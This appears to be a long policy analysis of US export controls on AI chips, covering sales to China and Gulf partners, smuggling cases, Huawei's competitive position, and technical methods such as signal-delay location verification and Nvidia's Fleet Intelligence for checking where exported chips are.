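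The number stayed small partly because Beijing restricted purchases. In September 2025, China's internet regulator ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited by InnovationAus. Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities were accepting fewer and fewer H200s by autumn 2026.

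Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, announced the halt on November 17, the day after BIS issued its new rule. She gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Huang was back in charge by early December, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect the old arrangement to return.

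When Washington offered chips, Beijing didn't let companies buy many and chose self-reliance instead, which weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing had learned from earlier controls not to rely on those suppliers. That may well be true, but it makes the damage hard to undo, because a license that the next administration could withdraw is unlikely to restore China's trust.

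The trial doesn't confirm the fear that huge numbers of chips would reach China either, because so few arrived. It lasted less than a year, and a better chip or a longer guarantee might have appealed more to Beijing. Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's hardware, since they kept renting it abroad on a much larger scale.

### Why AI research decides what a lead is worth

Whether a lead of a few months is worth the sales American companies lose to the controls depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers already use models to write code and make chips run more efficiently. The extreme case is what Rhodium calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks this isn't possible yet but may be near.

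If AI speeds up research only gradually, a country that is four months behind gets each new ability four months late. The delay could matter in a war or for a particular cyberattack, but the country would soon have the same tools.

A sudden acceleration in AI research would make the same lead much more valuable. Suppose research becomes five times as fast once a model reaches a certain level, and an American company gets there four months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese company reaches that level, the American company has made as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. If strict enforcement had added four months to the lag, it would have made 40 months' worth.

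The gap in computing power would also matter more if AI systems did research, because they need chips both to run and to do experiments. The country with 12 times the computing power could run many more of them. The other country's progress would then speed up less and it would fall further behind, unless the systems discovered methods that needed much less computing power and it could copy them.

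Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls expect such an acceleration soon, and they argue that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in chips. Anthropic also argues that if models that build their successors are dangerous, American developers may need to slow down, and that they can risk doing so only if China's developers slow down too. Huang regards self-improvement as an ordinary step in the development of AI, which makes a short lead less valuable relative to a large market.

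The date of the acceleration matters as much as the size of the effect. Strict enforcement would reduce China's computing power most before Chinese factories could replace the lost chips, so it is most valuable if the acceleration comes in 2027 or 2028. If it comes in the 2030s, the United States might face a Chinese chip industry with several more years of practice, because China had no alternative to making its own chips.

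## The case for selling chips widely to allies and partners

Controls aimed at China also affect countries friendly to the United States, because smugglers and rental companies operate there. Nvidia, Microsoft and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, are among those who argue that American companies should be able to sell AI chips to nearly everyone except U.S. adversaries.

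Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also wrote that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first", and to more of them than any other country. The first principle is a reason to export chips, but the second would limit exports in a shortage, when Nvidia would have to serve American buyers first.

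### What supporters expect from wide sales

Supporters mainly argue that early customers keep buying from the same supplier. Programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on CUDA, the company's programming platform. A country that fills its data centers with these chips trains engineers who know CUDA and buys software that needs it, so when the chips are out of date, buying from Nvidia again is easiest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the AI race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and that whoever got there first would be hard to replace. Sacks likewise measures who is winning by market share.

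Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, add that foreign sales pay for research. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million, so a company with more customers can spend more on the next design.

Huang and Sacks also warn that Huawei will supply the buyers that American companies have to refuse. There is a precedent in mobile networks, where Huawei won a large share of the world market with cheap equipment and Chinese state loans. Washington then spent years persuading allies to remove the equipment.

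The European Commission argued in January 2025 that restrictions strain alliances, and BIS itself made the same argument in May. That strain could also weaken enforcement, because American officials depend on local customs officers and police to stop smuggled chips. A government that feels the United States has treated it unfairly may put less effort into finding them.

Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft rents them out in data centers around the world, so both would profit from the policy they recommend. When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked "how Mr. Huang spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also criticized Nvidia but said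 he wanted American companies to lead the world.

### Why sales to China are a separate question

Huang and Sacks have defended sales to China with similar arguments. Rhodium Group describes Huang's camp as betting that Chinese dependence on American computing power will give the United States leverage. But the case for selling chips to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) doesn't depend on that bet.

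The failure of the H200 sales to keep China dependent is weak evidence about what sales to allies would achieve. Beijing can tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, as it did in 2025, but it can't give that order to a buyer in Qatar. Selling chips to Chinese companies also adds directly to the computing power that the controls are meant to limit, and IST objects that the H200 sales improve China's ability to develop leading models. A chip sold to an Emirati company helps China only if someone diverts it or rents it to a Chinese user.

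Microsoft campaigned against limits on sales to partners, but in late 2025 it backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defense act.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to limit chip sales to partners was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last full week in office. It divided countries into three groups.

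| Group | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | A national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Sales effectively barred |

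The cap equaled about 50,000 H100s per country. A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count toward the cap.

Large companies could avoid the national cap by getting BIS's approval as trusted operators. A company from the United States or a close ally could then build in many countries without separate licenses, if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-group countries and put no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Companies from middle-group countries could apply for approval in one country at a time, with a limit of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

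The Biden administration's rule was meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to make it harder to divert chips through third countries. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would damage American leadership. Microsoft objected mainly to the caps on chip purchases. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that customers who couldn't be sure of buying more chips in three years would start looking for another supplier, which would help China. He wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centers.

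The European Commission complained that the rule split the single market, since only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Nobody had presented Poland or Portugal as a major smuggling route, so it was hard to justify limiting data centers in Warsaw but not in Berlin.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it, and issue a replacement. The agency said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

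Later events suggest the rule had more merit than its critics allowed. By November 2025, Megaspeed alone had imported far more chips than the cap would have allowed a whole country. A company that couldn't explain its ownership would have had trouble getting approval as a trusted operator, so the rule might well have limited Megaspeed's later purchases. But BIS could have investigated Megaspeed without capping Switzerland's chip imports. The rule's weakness was that it sorted buyers mainly by country, while the known cases depended on what particular companies did.

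### The American AI Exports program

In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports program to promote sales abroad. Groups of companies propose complete packages to sell to a foreign country or region. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming.

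The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing. The Export-Import Bank can lend to the buyer or guarantee its loans, and the International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risks. This support responds to one of Huawei's strengths, since Chinese state banks often finance Chinese exports. A country that can't pay several billion dollars upfront may choose a supplier more for its financing than for its chips.

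A complete package also ties the buyer to more American suppliers than a chip sale would, because a buyer of chips alone could run Chinese models on them. But selection doesn't exempt the companies from export controls. Under the November 2026 rule, a package for Indonesia may need a chip license from one part of the Commerce Department while another part promotes the package.

### The agreements with the Gulf states

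The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and they want to become centers for AI. Washington used to withhold chips from them because of their close business ties with China. President Trump announced agreements with both on a visit in May 2025. The Emirati plan included a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati AI company G42. Reuters reported at the time that the draft terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

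The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026, BIS went much further for the UAE by moving it into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies (the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licenses for AI chips. American companies operating there, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need them either.

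The UAE's license exemption for AI chips covers only approved recipients, though some news reports described it as covering the whole country. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that BIS has to approve recipients by name, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also describes a list of specific parties. An unlisted cloud company in Dubai can't use the exemption, so the system is stricter than the one that let Megaspeed buy chips in Southeast Asia.

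Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 can now buy AI chips without a numerical limit but must "become American" within nine months, which would be by about April 2027. If that only means registering a company in the United States, the safeguard is weak, because the Chinese-owned companies Aivres and RiCloud are both in California. An American owner with control over which customers G42 serves would be a stronger safeguard. Mattone adds that critics fear G42's computing power could end up rented to China.

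The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the upgrade were only partly about chips. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign against Iran. Morgan Lewis also mentions Emirati commitments to protect American technology. Rewarding an ally with chips is normal foreign policy, but the UAE's help in a war isn't evidence that its data centers check their customers.

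The July rule covers only the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 84 megawatts would run about 42,000 chips, about 25,000 of them for the American customer.

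Qatar got its own agreement on November 23, 2026, a week after BIS announced tighter rules for Southeast Asia. Under it, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips, including up to 200,000 for data centers there that American companies own, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the closer ties with Israel, Qatar and the UAE as part of an effort to counter China.

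| Partner | Number of chips | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No numerical limit for approved buyers | BIS approves buyers by name; G42 must "become American" |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 Blackwells for Humain in the November 2025 approval | Security and reporting requirements |
| Qatar | 300,000 | Up to 200,000 go to American-owned data centers |
| Israel | More than 200,000 by 2030 | A commercial plan, not a government quota |

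Policy has loosened considerably since the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped a country at about 13,000 GB300 chips. If Qatar buys GB300s, 100,000 of them may go to owners other than American companies, almost eight times that cap.

### Whether Huawei could take the market

Huawei can't replace Nvidia in these countries soon. If each chip planned for Qatar and Israel had the power of 2.5 H100s, together they would equal about 1.25 million H100s, which is 40% more computing power than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The deliveries will take several years, but Chinese developers also want more chips than Huawei can supply.

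Every chip that Huawei exports is also one that a Chinese developer doesn't get. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, an Ascend chip sold to Malaysia is a small gain for the United States. Huawei would still benefit from foreign engineers who learned its software and reported its faults, so Beijing might give up some chips for a few prominent projects abroad.

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips. Sacks called it proof that China's full set of AI technology had arrived, but the government withdrew the announcement within about a day. Together, the chips would have had less computing power than the 2,300 Blackwells INF Tech rented in Jakarta. BIS had also just warned companies that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls, which gave buyers another reason to hesitate.

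The warning about Huawei is more convincing for the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei could make enough chips in 2030 to have some left to export. Countries that build large data centers in 2027 will be replacing their chips at about that time, and their earlier choice of supplier could matter.

For now, a buyer who can't get a license for Nvidia chips is more likely to rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google than to buy from Huawei. The November 2026 rule encourages this by exempting American companies that meet reporting requirements. Denying a license to a Malaysian cloud company may therefore not reduce Nvidia's sales, because an American cloud company can buy the same chips and serve the same customers.

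### Whether exports leave fewer chips for Americans

Critics of wide sales say that a chip sent abroad is one that an American company can't use. Supporters say that foreign sales pay for American research. These arguments can't both be strong at the same time. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing to sell to Qatar costs the company little, because someone else will buy the chips. If Nvidia has chips left over, selling them to Qatar takes nothing from Americans.

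Demand has exceeded supply for most of the AI boom, which supports the critics' argument. But the Qatari order is about 5% of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is likely to make in 2026, so it would reduce the supply for other buyers only slightly, especially if Nvidia delivers over several years. Most of the chips may also go to American companies, which could use them to train models or serve American customers, so the sale would change where those chips are located more than who uses them.

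A lack of electricity can also keep American companies from using more chips at home. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked data center space with power. A chip that would otherwise sit in storage in Virginia is more useful in Qatar, but the United States then depends on a foreign government to keep it running and safe. Safety is a concern because the Gulf states are close to Iran and data centers are easy targets.

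The research argument is weaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its sales on research in its 2025 fiscal year, so $20 billion in sales would correspond to about $2 billion of research. But that year the company spent about $13 billion on research and about $34 billion buying back its own shares, so it could have paid for much more research without extra sales. The argument fits a smaller chipmaker with little spare cash better than it fits Nvidia.

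### How strong the software tie is

DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, shows that switching away from Nvidia is hard. A developer has to rewrite the code that depends on CUDA and find new faults in a system that fewer people have used. Most countries have fewer engineers who could do this than DeepSeek has.

But large companies switch when the savings are big enough. Google trains its models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Many developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that can run on several makers' chips, so only part of their work depends on CUDA. People who use a finished model over the internet don't notice which chip it runs on. Dependence on CUDA is therefore strongest among companies that train or modify models and weak among the far larger number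 that only use them.

Buying American chips doesn't commit a country to American models either. Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models run on Nvidia hardware, and Huang has encouraged companies to use those models where they are cheaper. His first and third principles can therefore lead to data centers full of American chips running Chinese models. That result would satisfy Nvidia but might not satisfy a government that wants American AI to set the world's standards. The AI Exports program, with its complete packages, comes closer to that aim.

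The need for new chips probably ties buyers to the United States more strongly than software does. A data center loses its advantage if its owner can't buy the next generation of chips, so the owner has a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, and turmoil at the company in November 2026 put that bet in doubt. Such dependence gives the United States influence, but each time it uses that influence, it gives buyers a reason to look for a second supplier.

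### Whether wide sales feed smuggling

Selling more chips gives smugglers more to divert and more places to hide an order. Sacks dismissed this danger in June 2025, saying that server racks weigh two tons and that an inspector could easily check whether they were still there. But prosecutors in the Super Micro case described dummy servers, which suggests that inspectors can be fooled. Huang also differed from Sacks, telling the Senate that smuggling was "too complex" for any company to stop alone.

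Another warning comes from Indonesia, where officials searched the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI requested and found server racks with the AI chips missing. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, this suggests that the company never installed the chips there. The finding doesn't show where the chips went.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. If the same share of Qatar's chips were smuggled, that would be about 10,000 chips, enough to train a large model. But the average is a poor guide to any one sale, because the buyers in the big smuggling cases were little-known companies with unclear owners or no obvious use for so many chips. None of those cases involved chips taken from a data center run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A sale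 of 200,000 chips to American companies in Qatar may therefore be safer than a sale of 2,000 to a company with no obvious use for them.

Rentals are a larger problem for supporters of wide sales, because a reputable operator can openly rent chips to a Chinese developer. Alibaba and ByteDance used chips in Southeast Asia that were part of the export boom supporters celebrated as the spread of American technology. Sales to partners keep computing power away from China only if the seller also controls who uses the chips.

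### How partner governments responded to the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, BIS announced that it would require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Southeast Asian governments reacted cautiously. None of them announced retaliation or said it would turn to Huawei.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and did not condone companies that used the country to get around other countries' laws. They also wanted "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies because, as Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, the rule requires licenses for chips going to Singaporean and other non-American operators but exempts the American cloud companies they compete with. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries mentioned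 this exemption in their statement.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said there was still a strong basis for working with Washington. But the country's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). If that is right, poor American cooperation was already making enforcement harder before the rule.

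Malaysia has more to lose, since data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said operators should comply with the US chip rules, and he planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once the requirements were clear. He said he had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted the United States to supply names and shipping documents, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

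Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. American officials do have evidence about Malaysia, such as the trade gap and the seized servers, but a government can act on a shipping document more easily than on a statistic. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia told operators not to host or serve them.

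Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC the country was prepared for the rule. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she said, and promised closer checks on data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

Investors reacted more strongly than governments. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped. But the article appeared on November 13, three days before BIS announced the rule. The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls must have caused that freeze, so it can't be blamed entirely on the rule itself.

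A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never be built. He said operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers they hoped to attract, because the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. Some of the lost capacity was therefore speculative. Much of the rest would have served the Chinese companies that BIS wants to keep out, so losing it is the purpose of the rule.

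The reactions so far don't support the claim that restrictions quickly drive partners away. But they came within weeks of the announcement, from governments that had no other supplier and wanted favorable treatment. If Huawei has chips to export in 2030, governments such as Malaysia's may see the 2026 restrictions differently.

### Selling widely on conditions

Selling large numbers of chips to buyers who accept checks is a middle course between capping sales to most of the world and selling openly. Microsoft proposed something like this in 2025, when it asked BIS to drop the Diffusion Rule's caps but keep its security standards. The Emirati and Qatari agreements and the November rule's exemption for American companies are also versions of this policy.

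The conditions can cover who owns the data center, who may use it and what the operator must report. IST describes a trade-off between commercial competitiveness and security, and expects that controlling remote access would require operators to know more about their customers. A rental company would have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, since a Singaporean startup may be a front for a Chinese parent. Such checks would address both smuggling and rentals, which a cap on chips does not directly address.

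Preferring American operators makes enforcement easier, because BIS can punish them at home and they have more to lose than a company like Megaspeed. But partner governments want local companies to own some of the computing power, and they may see a rule that favors Amazon and Microsoft as protectionist. Such a rule would also weaken the claim that the United States is sharing its technology.

Approving particular companies, as BIS does in the UAE, avoids part of that problem. The agency could also release chips in stages, with each new batch approved only after inspectors had seen the previous one running. If Qatar received its 300,000 chips in ten equal batches, diverters could take at most 30,000 before a failed inspection stopped the next delivery. G42 went from a limit of 35,000 chips to no limit in eight months, which looks like such a system, but BIS hasn't published an inspection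 record that would justify the change.

Conditions also take staff and time to administer. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about once a year, so an honest Singaporean company that waits a year for a license gets hardware that its American competitors are already replacing. How much Singapore's "trusted access" is worth will depend on how quickly BIS can tell such a company from one like Megaspeed.

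## Ways to check where exported chips are

Conditions on chip sales work only if someone can find out when a buyer breaks them. After a server leaves the United States, BIS often has only paperwork as evidence of where it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check on users after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

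Better checks would help supporters of tighter controls learn of smuggling sooner and give supporters of wide sales an alternative to restricting whole countries. Brass and Aarne argue in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that technology against diversion could reduce the need for country-wide bans and license requirements. Suppose smugglers divert 3% of exported chips, or 9,000 of every 300,000 sold. If checks cut the share to 1%, the United States could sell 900,000 chips and lose the same number.

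### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification by signal delay relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

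Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so:

Maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either.

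Radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Using that speed in the formula raises the maximum distance to 1,500 kilometers, which still excludes China. The table shows, for three places, how quickly a chip would have to reply to rule out a nearby restricted location.

| Landmark server | Restricted place | Distance | Slowest acceptable reply, fiber speed | Slowest acceptable reply, vacuum speed |
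|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

The test therefore works well in Singapore and Malaysia, where much of the suspected smuggling happens, and less well near a restricted country's border. It shows that a chip is outside China but not that it is in the right building. Jakarta is about 900 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could pass the same 10-millisecond test. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so INF Tech's rented Blackwells in Jakarta would have passed.

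A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as 356 milliseconds, about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. After some experiments with real response times, IAPS expected that a test assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would fail nearby chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

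Repeating the test reduces this problem. Detours and congestion can only add time, so the fastest of many replies gives the best estimate of the distance. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row and flagging a chip only if the results stay suspicious for hours or days. More landmark servers near large data centers would also help.

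### What the test needs and where it fails

The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy and software that answers the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's recent chips already contain such keys and that researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the test on H100s. It estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is only about $2 for each chip that Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

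The owner also has to cooperate. An AI chip usually can't connect to the internet by itself, so the server's main processor relays the messages, and the owner has to let them through the data center's firewall.

A chip in a box can't reply to a location check. This is a serious gap, because the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly moved the servers on before anyone installed them. But if BIS had a registry of every exported chip, with its owner and planned location, it could investigate chips that hadn't come online by the expected date. Some of these chips would belong to honest buyers still waiting for electricity or a finished building, and an inspector could visit those buyers.

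Smugglers could also try to fake a chip's location by using unusually fast connections or taking over a landmark server. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

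IAPS concludes that the test would not always stop a determined government but would make cheating harder and riskier. To cheat, a company like Megaspeed, with more than 100,000 chips, would have to fake the location of every missing chip month after month, which is much more work than preparing a warehouse for one visit.

### Inspections, samples and signed statements

Avellar and Grunewald compare the signal-delay test with other checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. Their ratings are judgments, not test results.

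| Check | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export and shipping documents | Low | Forged documents |
| Visiting the data center | High | High cost, staged sites |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | Staged sites, AI-generated video |
| Asking the owner to send in chips picked at random | High | Needs a chip registry and secure offices abroad |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Works only when chips are online |

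The high rating for visits depends on what the inspectors do. Counting boxes failed in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors say there were dummy servers and a defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present, look for tampering on the labels and make sure the machines work. A message signed by a running chip would be stronger proof than a serial number on a sticker.

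Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find 37% of the chips. If inspectors had asked to see just 10 chips, picked at random from the list of everything Megaspeed had bought, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one was missing (1 − 0.63^10). Even if only 5% of the chips had been missing, a sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of including a missing chip. Inspectors must pick the sample from sales records, because an owner who picks it will choose chips it still has.

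The same arithmetic makes it effective to request the return of randomly chosen chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to an American embassy or trade office, which in most cases is too little time to fetch it secretly from China. Data centers already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one American fleet that Avellar and Grunewald cite, so returning a small sample would add little work. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake.

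Inspectors who check only a company's official data center could miss chips held elsewhere. International nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in Iraq in the 1980s, when they concentrated on the facilities the country had declared and missed its secret weapons program.

The cheapest check is an owner's attestation, a signed statement of where the chips are. A false statement gives prosecutors another charge to bring, which may deter a company with a reputation to protect. It is unlikely to deter a smuggler who has already falsified the export records. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a chip's signed proof of its own identity, which is much harder to fake.)

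### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this work, a free tool for data center operators called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The customer installs a program on its servers that reports each chip's power use, temperature and faults, as Nvidia explains on its developer blog. Every day, or on request, the chips also sign a record of their identity and software, which Nvidia checks. The tool can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long communication with Nvidia's servers takes, according to a Reuters report summarized by TechInformed.

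At first, it was optional for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this might limit its value against smugglers, who had no reason to sign up. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia announced it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so the requirement doesn't cover every foreign customer.

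The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, which is an improvement. It might not cover RiCloud, which has a Chinese parent but is based in California. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, didn't buy directly from Nvidia, so the requirement would have applied to it only if the server maker had passed the requirement on.

The software also has technical limits. The signed identity check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on the H100 or H200, although the H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend it. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement, less than 2% of the number Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. Because the customer runs the program, a smuggler can remove it. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether Nvidia investigates chips that stop reporting and refuses to sell more to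 owners who can't explain why.

Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. If BIS has to request an audit, the audit could come months after the chips have gone, as it did in the Super Micro case. Automatic reports of missing chips would be more useful. They would also be a good first step for Nvidia, since Huang told the Senate in December that the company was committed to sharing information with the government.

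Some sellers are willing to accept the software in return for easier approvals. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get chips. He also worried that the November rule would slow honest buyers and end up "vilifying an entire region".

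### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has resisted making location checks compulsory. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of whether the technology would work, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, the association opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

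Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, was more positive in private. Its representatives never put anything in writing, but he recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes this account, which Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

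Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account of a private conversation is hard to check. Nvidia sells software that can estimate which country a chip is in, which is better evidence that the basic idea is feasible. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip design company Rambus says that authenticated connections can solve the problem of false replies.

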